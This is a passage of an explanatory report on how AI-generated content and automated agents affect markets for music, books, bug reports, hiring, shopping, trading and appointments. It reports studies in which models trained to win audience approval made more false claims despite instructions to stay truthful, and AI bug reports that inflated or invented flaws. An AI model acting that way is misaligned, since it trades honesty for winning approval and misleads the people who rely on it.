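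Uploads of generated songs roughly tripled between September 2025 and June 2026, even with most of these measures in place. One likely reason is that operators send the same songs to many services, so those who earn nothing on Deezer may still make money elsewhere. Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* notes that Deezer's September figures imply about 107,000 new tracks a day, close to the 99,000 that the data company Luminate counted across streaming platforms.

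Deezer's policy also makes it hard to tell how much people want to hear generated music. Deezer attributes these songs' small share of streams to their exclusion from recommendations. In a survey it commissioned, 97% of people could not tell generated songs from a human one in a blind test, so listeners might play many more of them if Deezer recommended them.

### Do generated books take sales from other books?

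Two studies of ebooks on Amazon reach different conclusions about authors who write without AI. Reimers and Waldfogel sampled books from all 30 of Amazon's categories and ran an AI-text detector on 1,000-word previews. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran a detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels in genres such as romance and crime, then matched each novel with its daily sales.

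| | New ebooks in all categories | Self-published genre novels |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
| What counts as an AI book | Any AI text in the preview | AI text in more than a quarter of the book |
| Supply | AI books rose from 30% of releases in 2023 to over 60% during 2025 | AI books were 20% of titles released from 2023 to early 2026 |
| Consumption | AI books got 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month | AI books made 12.1% of sales up to 90 days after release |
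| Books without AI | About as many ratings per book as before | Less revenue per book in seven of eight genres between 2023 and 2025 |

Both studies could be right. Reimers and Waldfogel use ratings to estimate how many people read a book, and their sample includes subjects such as law and medicine, where books don't compete with generated romances for readers. Genre novelists are probably more exposed, because their readers read many similar books.

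Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the number of novels with sales in a quarter grew 19-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while revenue grew only ninefold. Revenue per book in the sample therefore fell by more than half, but the sample's design may explain part of that drop. It contains only books released since January 2023, so it covers one quarter's releases at first and thirteen by early 2026. The number of books on sale would have grown a great deal even without AI, and older books usually sell less than new ones.

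Comparing books over the same period after release avoids this problem, and this comparison shows the fall in seven of eight genres. In the eighth, which covers fantasy, supernatural and horror, revenue per book rose by 35% for novels without AI text. AI books arrived latest in this genre and were least common there, so the pattern is consistent with AI books taking sales from others. The evidence is weak because the eight genres can differ in many other ways. Authors who adopted AI also left the group without AI text, which could have changed that group's average revenue even if nobody lost sales.

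Novels without AI text led AI books in share of sales, but their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers borrow from a shared pool of books, so the service works more like the streaming example than like a bookshop. Losses can also be larger in other media. In the image marketplace described earlier, sellers' sales of images made without AI fell by about a third.

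### Why more bad books can still help readers

Nobody can reliably predict which books readers will like, so publishing more books can produce more good ones even if the average quality falls. Suppose 1,000 books come out each month and 10% are worth reading. If AI triples the number of releases but only 5% are worth reading, readers have 150 good books to choose from instead of 100.

Reimers and Waldfogel found something similar on Amazon, where they ranked each month's new books within each category by popularity. As the number of releases grew, books in lower positions became more popular, but the top 200 did not. They estimate that AI books raised the total benefit readers get from new books by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The gain depends on the number of books. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), which summarises an earlier version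 of the study, reports that releasing the same number of books as before at the new, lower average quality would have cut the total benefit by 13%.

Cheap production also brings in new authors. More than 40% of books by authors who first published after 2022 contain AI text, compared with about 10% of books by established authors. In 2023, AI books got 89% fewer ratings than other books overall, but only 35% fewer when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author. Newcomers and less successful authors account for much of the gap between AI books and others, and that gap narrowed over the next two years.

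Some AI books do very well. The highest earner in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000. None of the novels in the sample disclosed whether they contained AI text, so we can't tell how many readers would have bought the AI books if they had known.

### The cost of sorting

The 7.2% gain leaves out the time readers spend looking for something good. Reimers and Waldfogel use a standard model of demand in which an extra book can never make readers worse off, because the model assumes they can ignore it without spending any time or effort. Conversable Economist's *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026) describes the extra choice as a modest gain if people can easily ignore low-quality work. Suppose a reader gets as much benefit from new books as from 100 hours of free time a year. The AI books are then worth about seven extra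 hours to her, and spending ten more minutes a week searching would cancel the gain.

Platforms also have to sort the new work. Deezer received about 180,000 new tracks a day in June 2026. At three minutes each, one day's tracks would take 9,000 hours to play, so Deezer relies on software to find the generated ones. It says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. About 90,000 human tracks arrive each day, so the detector could wrongly flag up to nine of them, and the musicians who made them would lose their place in recommendations.

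The true error rates may be higher. According to GBH's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025), Deezer's researchers acknowledged that the detector could identify songs only from certain generators and that people could bypass it. Deezer also sells the detector to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise how much music is generated and how accurate the detector is.

### Bug reports that nobody can ignore

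Software maintainers have to read reports of security flaws, whereas a streaming service can leave a song unplayed. This became a serious problem for curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and games consoles. The project used to run a *bug bounty*, which paid people for finding security flaws. AI made reports so easy to write that they were worth sending even with only a small chance of a reward. Many of the AI-written reports described functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened.

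Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, tried several ways to keep these reports out. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. Banning people didn't work well either, because they could open a new account the next day. The project ended the bounty at the start of February 2026.

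The false reports soon almost disappeared, but by April, reports overall were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Nearly all of them involved AI, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, about the same as before the flood. Ending the bounty may have discouraged false reports, but AI tools were also improving, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

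Better reports can take more work to review, because a maintainer can't dismiss them at a glance. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says each one takes hours or days. He quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Spending half an hour on each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time. Each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to check. If the person running the scan leaves the checking to someone else, the entry condition includes the 9 cents but not the $36.

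curl's maintainers asked to join a free scanning service run by Anthropic, and in November 2026 it sent them 45 reports in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the results of the maintainers' review.

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The service had found real problems in 41 of the 45 cases, but had described all 45 as vulnerabilities. In the one report that was completely wrong, it recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Thirteen days after the email arrived, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

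Ignoring minor reports isn't a solution either. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that if the project refuses to register a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another organisation will register it. In October the project began handling reports of low and medium severity in public, so that more people could help. This gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. It also doesn't reduce the work each report requires, though more people may share it.

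The reports have made curl better. Stenberg credits AI scanning tools with 200 to 300 fixes over eight to ten months. Many reports now include a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts to write. These flaws already existed, and attackers could have used the same tools to find them. But the maintainers do most of the checking, and everyone who uses curl benefits, including companies that pay nothing towards it. Stenberg would like more of those companies to buy support contracts so the project could hire more developers.

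## Finding the advantage: how rankings and automated judges choose winners

Platforms that receive more songs, products or applications than people can check often use an *automated judge*, a ranking algorithm or AI model that determines which competitor gets the exposure, the job or the sale. The competitors that best meet the judge's criteria win, so a new judge with different criteria can favour automated agents even if they become no faster or cheaper.

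### Ranking by engagement

Many social media platforms promote posts that attract more clicks and comments, which rewards anyone who tries many versions. Suppose a person writes one post and a program writes 19, all equally good on average, and the platform promotes only the most popular. Each of the 20 posts is equally likely to come first, so the program wins 95% of the time. If the platform ranked accounts by the average popularity of their posts, writing more posts would not help.

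In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how competing for an audience changes what AI models write. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated readers, played by another AI model, chose between them. El and Zou trained the models on the winning versions and the readers' comments, then compared each model with its untrained version on new items. A separate AI model checked the texts for false or misleading claims.

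| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Texts with false or misleading claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

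False claims rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Both models also used more populist language in campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more often in social media posts.

The study's best-known result, a 189% rise in disinformation on social media, applies only to Qwen. Llama's disinformation fell by 29%, and the average for the two models rose only from 4.7% to 5.2% of posts. The summary's election figures also combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

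False claims may not have persuaded the readers, since Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful. The readers saw only the texts, so they couldn't reward accuracy. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product information didn't mention the material. A trait that the judge doesn't check can get worse as a side effect, as accuracy did in the simulated market because only length had a price.

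People also preferred the pitches from Llama's trained version, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But El and Zou didn't include any human writers, so we can't tell whether this kind of training would help a program beat a person.

### AI judges and AI-written text

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models favour things that AI has described. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five AI models write alternatives. The same models then chose between the human and AI versions when recommending a product, paper or film. Thirteen people, six for each type of item, faced similar choices without knowing who had written each description.

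| Item described | People who chose GPT-4's version | AI judges that chose GPT-4's version | People who chose GPT-3.5's version | AI judges that chose GPT-3.5's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Scientific paper | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Film | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The difference is largest for products, where people preferred human writing and AI judges preferred AI writing. If real shoppers chose like the six people who judged the products, a seller using GPT-4's descriptions would sell less than one using human descriptions if people made all the choices. The seller using GPT-4's descriptions would win most sales once about 26% of shoppers let an AI model choose for them.

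The evidence of bias is weaker for papers and films, because people liked GPT-4's versions too. An earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), calls the result for papers inconclusive, since AI may write better abstracts. It also counted people with no preference as not choosing the AI text. Leaving them out raises people's preference for GPT-4's abstracts from 60% to 65%, which narrows the gap with the AI judges.

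If each model preferred its own writing, sellers would have to guess which model a customer uses. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data and found little sign of this. Models favoured their own text by about two percentage points beyond its appeal to other models, a difference small enough to be chance. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, so one AI-written description could work on many different judges. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI models describe brands, and the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.)

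Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, looked for a similar preference in job applications. They started with 2,245 résumés from before AI writing tools were common. AI models wrote a new opening summary for each résumé, using only the rest of its text, and then chose between their own summary and the original. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for differences in length, tone, wording and how closely each summary matched the résumé, the larger models' preference for their own summaries was between 67% and 82%. These figures are differences between two probabilities, so 82% means that the model chose its own summary 91% of the time and the person's 9%.

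Such adjustments can miss things that make one summary better than another. Xu and colleagues therefore asked 18 people to judge pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. The AI models tended to choose their own summaries even when people thought the human one was better. This is stronger evidence of bias, although only three people judged each type of pair, with 30 pairs each.

AI judges don't always favour their own work. The smallest model in the study had no clear preference for its own summaries over human ones, and GPT-4o preferred another model's summaries to its own. Żatuchin's review describes a study of 20 AI judges in which, when the quality was equal, eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models' answers. Another study in the review found that, on questions with a known solution, when strong models prefer their own answers it is mostly because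 those answers are right.

Xu and colleagues also simulated a contest in which five human-written and five AI-written résumés competed for four interviews. They report that the AI-written résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. If the 60% is a relative difference, the human-written résumés would get about 1.5 of the four interviews on average, instead of the two they would get with equal chances. If it is a difference in percentage points, like the 82% above, they would get 0.5.

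Simple changes reduced the preference for AI summaries. Telling the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the résumé cut Llama's preference from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61%. Letting two small models vote alongside the main judge cut the preference to 30% or less for all three models tested. But a panel that chose at random would also show no bias, so an employer would need to check that the panel still picks good candidates.

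### What AI shoppers respond to

An AI shopper can compare more products than most people would. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock online shop to test how it chooses. Each page showed eight similar products in two rows. The researchers shuffled the products, varied their prices and ratings, and added labels at random to measure each feature's effect separately.

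The table shows what happens to a product that an AI shopper would otherwise choose 10% of the time. We calculated the figures for price and position from the study's estimates.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
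| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Moving a product to the top row helped it more with AI shoppers than a 10% price cut did, although the move does nothing for the customer. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. In Magentic Marketplace, AI buyers similarly tended to take the first offer. AI shoppers may be no more biased by position than people are, since people also favour products near the top of a page and Allouah and colleagues didn't run the same test on human shoppers.

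The newest models almost always obeyed instructions about budget, colour or brand, but they were less reliable without such instructions. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

Sellers can also take advantage of AI shoppers' preferences. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description using the shoppers' past choices, and told it not to invent features. The product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points on average with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points. Only one seller at a time rewrote its description, so the gains might shrink if every seller did. The study didn't test human copywriters, who might do just as well if they could see the same data.

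### When a good application takes no effort

A carefully tailored application can help an employer choose a programmer even if the employer doesn't care about writing. Suppose it improves a programmer's chances by enough to be worth $5. Writing it takes $3 worth of a skilled programmer's time but $8 worth of an unskilled one's, so only the skilled programmer writes one. Economists call a costly action that reveals skill in this way a *signal*. If AI cuts the cost to a few cents, both will send one, and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

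*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines this change on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for small coding jobs. The data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Galdin and Silbert used an AI model to score how closely each application addressed the job, from 0 to 18.

Before ChatGPT, an extra point helped an applicant as much as lowering the bid by about $9, compared with only about $3 by 2024. Applications that were more tailored used to take longer to write, but among those written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones took less time. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, which gives employers another reason to let software sort them.

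Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market before ChatGPT as if applications revealed nothing about ability. Workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Skilled workers tended to charge more, so they lost work when employers had to rely more on price. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower wages more than made up for hiring less able workers.

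These figures describe an extreme case, since tailored applications still had some value in 2024. The simulation also infers ability from workers' bids and the time they spent on applications, so a skilled programmer who wrote hasty applications would count as less able.

AI writing tools can also help people whose skills are better than their writing. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which software that helped people write résumés increased hiring. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, workers no longer spent time on applications, but they lost more from lower wages and fewer jobs.

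Employers have started to rely more on reputation and work history. On Freelancer.com, a typical difference in reputation score was equivalent to a $28 difference in price before ChatGPT and a $46 difference in 2024. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that on the same site, the link between tailored cover letters and replies from employers weakened by 52% after the AI tool arrived, and employers paid more attention to work histories. This probably helps people with a good record and makes it harder for newcomers to get their first job.

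### Reputation when workers are never busy

A human freelancer with an excellent reputation can take only a few jobs at a time. If ten employers with similar jobs all prefer her, she might do one and leave nine for other workers. An automated agent in the same position could do all ten by running many copies of itself.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a labour market made up entirely of AI agents. The platform chose agents by price and by their reputation for each type of task. Agents with good reputations won a disproportionate share of the work when they could do many jobs at once.

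The concentration was lower when the work was more varied. Chiu and colleagues measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone gets the same amount and close to 1 if one participant gets nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types, because having more types let agents build reputations in different specialities. The 100 agents in this experiment acted at random, so clever strategies didn't cause the concentration.

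Chiu and colleagues then had eight AI models compete with each other and with two simple programs. The most successful model won 15% of the work, mainly by charging 55% of the advertised budget on average. The models invested more in their skills when their pay depended on the quality of their work, and less when the platform published winning bids, because they concentrated on undercutting each other.

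The simulation had no human workers, so we can't use it to estimate how many people would lose their jobs. Its results do suggest that people are most exposed where many jobs are alike and one reputation covers all of them. Human specialists may keep more of their work on a site that rates each skill separately, at least until automated agents earn good ratings in those skills too.

### How to test a judge for bias

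An automated agent that wins more often may be doing better work, or the judge may prefer its style. To tell which, we need to know how good the work is before the judge sees it. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) shows one way to do this for résumés. It starts with 14 résumés that meet every requirement of a job, then edits the evidence for particular qualifications to create 210 versions. Fifteen experts checked whether the versions differed in suitability as intended, with an average agreement of 81%. Since an AI model wrote the original résumés, the test would also need human-written ones to detect a preference for AI text.

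A platform for freelance programmers could run a fuller test:

1. Give a group of programmers the same small job, and have experts grade the results without knowing who did each one.
2. Ask each programmer to write an application, and have an AI model write another of similar length from the same facts. Check that neither version contains false claims.
3. Pair programmers whose grades clearly differ. Show the judge their applications in both orders, without the grades, and ask it to choose the better programmer.
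4. Repeat the test with every combination of human and AI writing, then give the same pairs to human recruiters.

Suppose the AI judge produces these results:

| Better programmer's application | Weaker programmer's application | Judge chooses the better programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Human-written | 70% |
| AI-written | AI-written | 60% |
| AI-written | Human-written | 85% |
| Human-written | AI-written | 40% |

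The last two rows show a bias towards AI writing. An unbiased judge would do about equally well in both, because the better programmer has the AI-written application in one and the human-written application in the other. The first two rows show how much the applications reveal about skill. The judge does worse when both are AI-written, so AI writing has made skill harder to see. If the judge had done better, AI writing would have described the programmers' skills more clearly.

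The human recruiters' results would show whether the bias is specific to AI judges. If recruiters also favoured AI-written applications, replacing the AI judge with people would not solve the problem, and the platform could ask for work samples instead.

The same test can include automated agents as workers. If experts grade an agent's code above a person's without knowing who wrote which, the agent deserves to win that job. If the judge chooses the agent when the person's code is better, the agent's advantage comes partly from the judge.

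A platform would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the judge's model. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's bias switched from the bottom row of products to the top, which redistributed sales although the products had not changed.

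## Changing the rules so that speed no longer wins

Under *first come, first served*, a platform gives an item to whichever request arrives first. It can remove the reward for speed through *batch allocation*, collecting requests over an interval and settling them together. Arriving earlier in the interval then gives a request no advantage, so the platform needs another way to choose. Stock exchanges can use price, and consulates, which don't charge for appointments, can use a lottery.

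### An auction every second

The once-a-second auctions that Budish and colleagues propose for stock exchanges would work as follows:

1. During the second, traders send, change and cancel orders without seeing one another's.
2. At the end of the second, the exchange adds up how many shares people want to buy and sell at each price.
3. The exchange finds the price at which the two totals match. Everyone who bid more buys at that price, and everyone who asked for less sells at it. If no price suits both sides, nobody trades.
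4. If too many people want to trade at exactly that price, orders left over from earlier auctions go first. Orders from the latest second share what remains.
5. The exchange publishes the price, the number of shares traded, and total supply and demand. Unfilled orders stay in for the next auction unless their owners withdraw them.

In the earlier example, a market maker offering a share at $10.01 lost most races to cancel its offer when news raised the value to $10.10. In an auction, it usually has time to cancel. If it doesn't, its rivals have to outbid each other to buy the share. A firm that bids $10.05 expects to lose to one that bids $10.06, so the rivals all bid close to $10.10, and the market maker receives about that much instead of the $10.01 it asked for.

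A small lead in speed is worth little in such an auction because it helps only when news arrives just before the end. A firm that reacts a millisecond faster than its rivals has only one millisecond in each second when it can respond to news and they can't, so its lead is worth about a thousandth of what it is worth in continuous trading. But a one-second interval doesn't help people who are ten seconds slower than a program, so consulates need a longer one.

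Auctions may also let sellers overcharge when some buyers have private information, as Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022) show in *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading*. In their example, a seller offers two shares, and one or two buyers arrive with equal probability. Buyers may know something that the seller doesn't, so each order raises the expected value of a share by $1. A seller who asks $1 for the first share and $2 for the second breaks even either way. By asking $1.50 for the first share instead, the seller makes 50 cents whenever only one buyer arrives.

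Undercutting this price doesn't pay. A rival who asks $1.49 gains 49 cents if one buyer arrives. If two arrive, both shares sell at $1.50 but are worth $2 each, so the rival loses 50 cents. In continuous trading, sellers see the first order before they price the second share, and competition removes the markup. Eibelshäuser and Smetak conclude that auctions can cost investors more than continuous trading when trading is brisk and much of it comes from people with private information. Letting traders make their orders depend on how many others want to buy or sell would solve the problem.

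### A lottery for appointments

The German Foreign Office asked researchers for help after resellers took over its consulates' appointments, according to the American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021). Hakimov and colleagues proposed a lottery in which applicants submit their names during the day and the system draws names for the open slots in the evening. If someone cancels, the slot goes into the next day's draw. At the appointment, the consulate checks that the visitor is the person whose name was drawn.

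If five people enter a draw for four slots, each has an 80% chance of getting one. An applicant who pays a booking firm to apply for her has the same chance, because the firm can only enter her name, so she gains nothing by paying. If the firm also enters 995 fake names, the chance falls to 0.4% for every real applicant, including its customer. The firm then holds nearly all the slots but can't sell them, because any slot it cancels goes back into the draw.

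The lottery works only if speed doesn't matter and a slot can't pass from a fake name to a customer.

| Does speed matter? | Can a slot pass from a fake name to a customer? | What a booking firm can sell |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Slots that it has already taken under fake names |
| Yes | No | A fast booking in the customer's own name |
| No | Yes | Slots that it wins by flooding the lottery with fake names |
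| No | No | The same chance that the customer would have by applying herself |

A strict name check alone leaves the firm in business, because applicants know they can't beat the software and so give the firm their names in advance. A lottery alone fails too, because the firm can enter thousands of names and resell what it wins. Lotteries are therefore unsuitable for most concerts, where checking everyone's identity at the door takes too long. The Czech embassy that puts emailed requests in random order also has to tie each request to one applicant from the start.

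German consulates tried delaying the release of cancelled slots, but booking software still detected them first when they reappeared. Releasing slots at unannounced times can even help the software, because it checks the site all day and people don't.

A waiting list would also prevent resale, but people may join before they need anything. Hakimov and colleagues cite rental flats in Stockholm, where the wait had reached 20 years and parents put newborn babies on the list. In a lottery, an unlucky applicant can lose many times in a row, so the consulate could give people more entries the longer they have waited.

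### Resellers in the laboratory

Hakimov and colleagues tested both systems with 240 participants in Berlin. Each group had one reseller and five applicants competing for four slots. In half the rounds, only three applicants took part, so there were enough slots for everyone. A slot was worth between 50 and 100 points to an applicant. The reseller could pay 150 points to enter the market and then set a price. Each applicant then decided whether to buy from the reseller or apply directly.

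The experiment used rules in place of booking software. Under first come, first served, the reseller could take any number of slots before the applicants could book. Under the lottery, the reseller could submit up to ten million applications. Software's speed advantage over people was therefore an assumption, and the experiment tested whether resale would be profitable under each system.

The table covers the last five rounds of each version, when everyone had experience of both systems.

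| | First come, first served, five applicants | First come, first served, three applicants | Lottery, five applicants | Lottery, three applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resellers who entered | 79% | 47% | 20.5% | 7.5% |
| Average profit of all resellers, in points | 23 | –20 | –23 | –10 |
| Applicants' average gain, in points | 37 | 55 | 69 | 74 |

(Resellers who stayed out count as making zero. The gains with five applicants are scaled up, since only four of them could get a slot.)

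Resale was profitable only when slots were first come, first served and applicants outnumbered them. When the lottery began, 29 of the 40 resellers entered the market with five applicants, probably because resale had just been profitable. Only six entered in the final round. Across all rounds of this version, resellers entered 137 times and made a profit twice, 15 points each time.

Under first come, first served, resellers also made less than the 70 points a round that theory predicted. Applicants refused to buy in about a quarter of the cases where the price was below what the slot was worth to them, perhaps to punish the reseller. Someone who needs a visa to join her family might be less willing to refuse, so real resellers could earn more.

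Fake names still did some harm under the lottery. With five applicants, about a tenth of the slots went unused because some resellers flooded the draw, even at a loss. A similar share went unused under first come, first served, because some applicants refused to pay. A firm that wanted to disrupt a consulate could still flood its lottery unless the consulate checked names before the draw.

Resale tends to give slots to the people who value them most, because they are willing to pay the most. In the experiment, this effect was small when all four slots were filled. At a real consulate, willingness to pay also depends on income, so resellers' customers may be richer than other applicants without needing the appointment more.

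### Selling tickets for what they are worth

Concert tickets are usually easy to transfer, so a lottery wouldn't stop resale. An auction can remove the incentive to resell by raising the original price to what a reseller could charge.

Resellers used to queue for tickets, but software now lets them buy large numbers online. Bhave and Budish (2017), in *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets*, cite estimates by the ticket seller Ticketmaster that about 20% of tickets were resold and that resellers had bought as many as 90% of the tickets for some events. In 2003, Ticketmaster began auctioning some of the best seats at concerts. The highest bidders got the seats closest to the stage, and each paid what they had bid.

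Bhave and Budish compared auction prices for 576 concerts in 2007 with what tickets in the same row fetched on eBay, after eBay's fees.

| | Fixed price | Auction |
|---|---|---|
| Average original price | $145 | $274 |
| Average resale margin | $136 | $6 |

The auctions nearly eliminated the average resale margin, leaving $6 a ticket, and roughly doubled performers' income from these seats. The most active 1% of bidders still made an average of $19 a ticket by reselling. Tickets resold more than 30 days before a concert made $41, while those resold later lost $24. If many late sellers were getting rid of tickets they had failed to sell elsewhere, the $6 average understates the profit from reselling. Even $41 would be 70% below the margin at fixed prices.

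Auctions don't benefit every fan. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Market design and live events* (2023), Budish gives the example of a $50 ticket with a resale value of $200. A fan who would have gotten the ticket for $50 is worse off under an auction. A fan who would have bought it from a reseller may save some fees, but the performer gets most of the gain. Consulates that want to serve people regardless of income would therefore have good reason to prefer a lottery.

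Ticketmaster's auctions had almost disappeared by 2012. Bhave and Budish suggest that fans preferred the simplicity of fixed prices and that many people found ticket auctions distasteful. Ticketmaster also had a growing resale business, which handled $1.2 billion of tickets in 2015 and charged fees of about 20% to 25% of the resale price. Ticketmaster would collect $56 to $70 in fees on a ticket resold for $280, so it could earn more from resale than from preventing it.

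Performers who want to keep prices low can instead put names on tickets. For Miley Cyrus's 2009 tour, fans had to show the credit card they had used to buy the ticket. Named tickets can leave seats empty when their holders can't attend, as happened at the 2012 London Olympics, where many tickets had gone to corporate sponsors. Returning unwanted tickets to a new draw, as in the appointment lottery, could fill more seats.

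### Taiwan moves the other way

Exchanges rarely switch between auctions and continuous trading, so there is little direct evidence of the effects. The best comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange replaced five-second auctions with continuous trading on 23 March 2020, the reverse of what Budish and colleagues recommend. The exchange had earlier cut the time between auctions from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, and Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that these cuts improved the market overall. The effect of the 2020 switch is harder to isolate because a sell-off that month had just cut the value of Taiwan's shares by $340 billion in two weeks (Taipei Times, 2020).

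*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared 100 of the largest Taiwanese companies with similar companies in South Korea, where the trading rules did not change. The main comparison leaves out February to April 2020 to reduce the effect of the pandemic, but including those months gave similar results.

They divided the cost of trading immediately into two parts, which the table gives in basis points. The first is what market makers lose when the price moves against them in the 15 seconds after a trade, which happens when the other trader was faster or better informed. The second is market makers' remaining costs and their profit. We added the two parts to get the total after the switch.

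| | Before the switch | After the switch | Change relative to Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses to faster or better-informed traders | 4.7 | 8.4 | +36% |
| Other costs and profit | 17.7 | 15.1 | –11% |
| Total cost of trading immediately | 22.4 | 23.5 | +5% |

The losses rose by about 80% in Taiwan, but the estimated effect of the new rules was only a 36% increase after a comparison with Korea and adjustments for changes in trading. Using data from Taiwan alone would have more than doubled that estimate.

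Trading costs rose mainly in frequently traded shares. In the least traded third of shares, market makers' other costs and profit fell enough to offset their extra losses. Total trading volume rose about 6% relative to Korea. Indriawan and colleagues attribute this to more latency arbitrage, though their data don't show who made each trade.

A 5% rise in trading costs adds about NT$11 for an investor who buys and later sells NT$100,000 of shares, compared with the NT$300 Taiwan charges in tax on the sale. The rise would matter much more to a fund that trades every day than to someone who holds shares for years.

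### Why a market maker reached the opposite verdict

Citadel Securities, a large market maker, concluded in *Market Lens* (2022) that the same switch had saved investors between NT$550 million and NT$1.36 billion a year. It reported that the number of shares on offer at the best five prices had more than doubled and that spreads had narrowed.

The studies partly measured different things. Indriawan and colleagues found about 3% fewer shares on offer at the best price, though the evidence was weak, while Citadel Securities counted the shares at the best five prices together. There could be slightly fewer shares at the best price and many more at the next four. The extra shares would help investors with very large orders, but the average trade was only about 7,300 shares, and many trades can be filled at the best price alone.

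The disagreement over spreads is harder to reconcile. An auction has no publicly quoted spread, so both studies needed a substitute. Indriawan and colleagues used the best unfilled orders left after each auction. Citadel Securities measured how much prices moved over two minutes, which fell from 0.0147% to 0.0139%. But prices also move because of news, so this measure can fall without trading becoming cheaper. Citadel Securities didn't adjust its estimate of savings for changes in other markets.

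The paper compared volume and price stability in Taiwan and Hong Kong over the year before and the year after the switch, including the worst weeks of the pandemic. Prices became steadier in Taiwan and less steady in Hong Kong. It reports an 18% improvement, but two thirds of this comes from the change in Hong Kong, so the result depends heavily on whether Taiwan's prices would otherwise have changed as Hong Kong's did. Indriawan and colleagues measured volatility by the gap between each day's highest and lowest prices, and found that Taiwan's prices became about 5% more volatile relative to Korea's.

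The two studies have similar results for volume. Trading grew by 95% in Taiwan and 80% in Hong Kong. Citadel Securities calls this a 15% gain for Taiwan, but 15 is the difference in percentage points. Relative to Hong Kong, Taiwan's volume rose by about 8% (1.95 / 1.80), close to the other study's 6%.

Neither study isolates the effect of continuous trading. According to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024), the exchange introduced several new order types on the day continuous trading began. For example, traders could now place an order to buy at whatever price was available, or one that cancelled any part that didn't trade immediately. These options may have attracted some of the extra trading.

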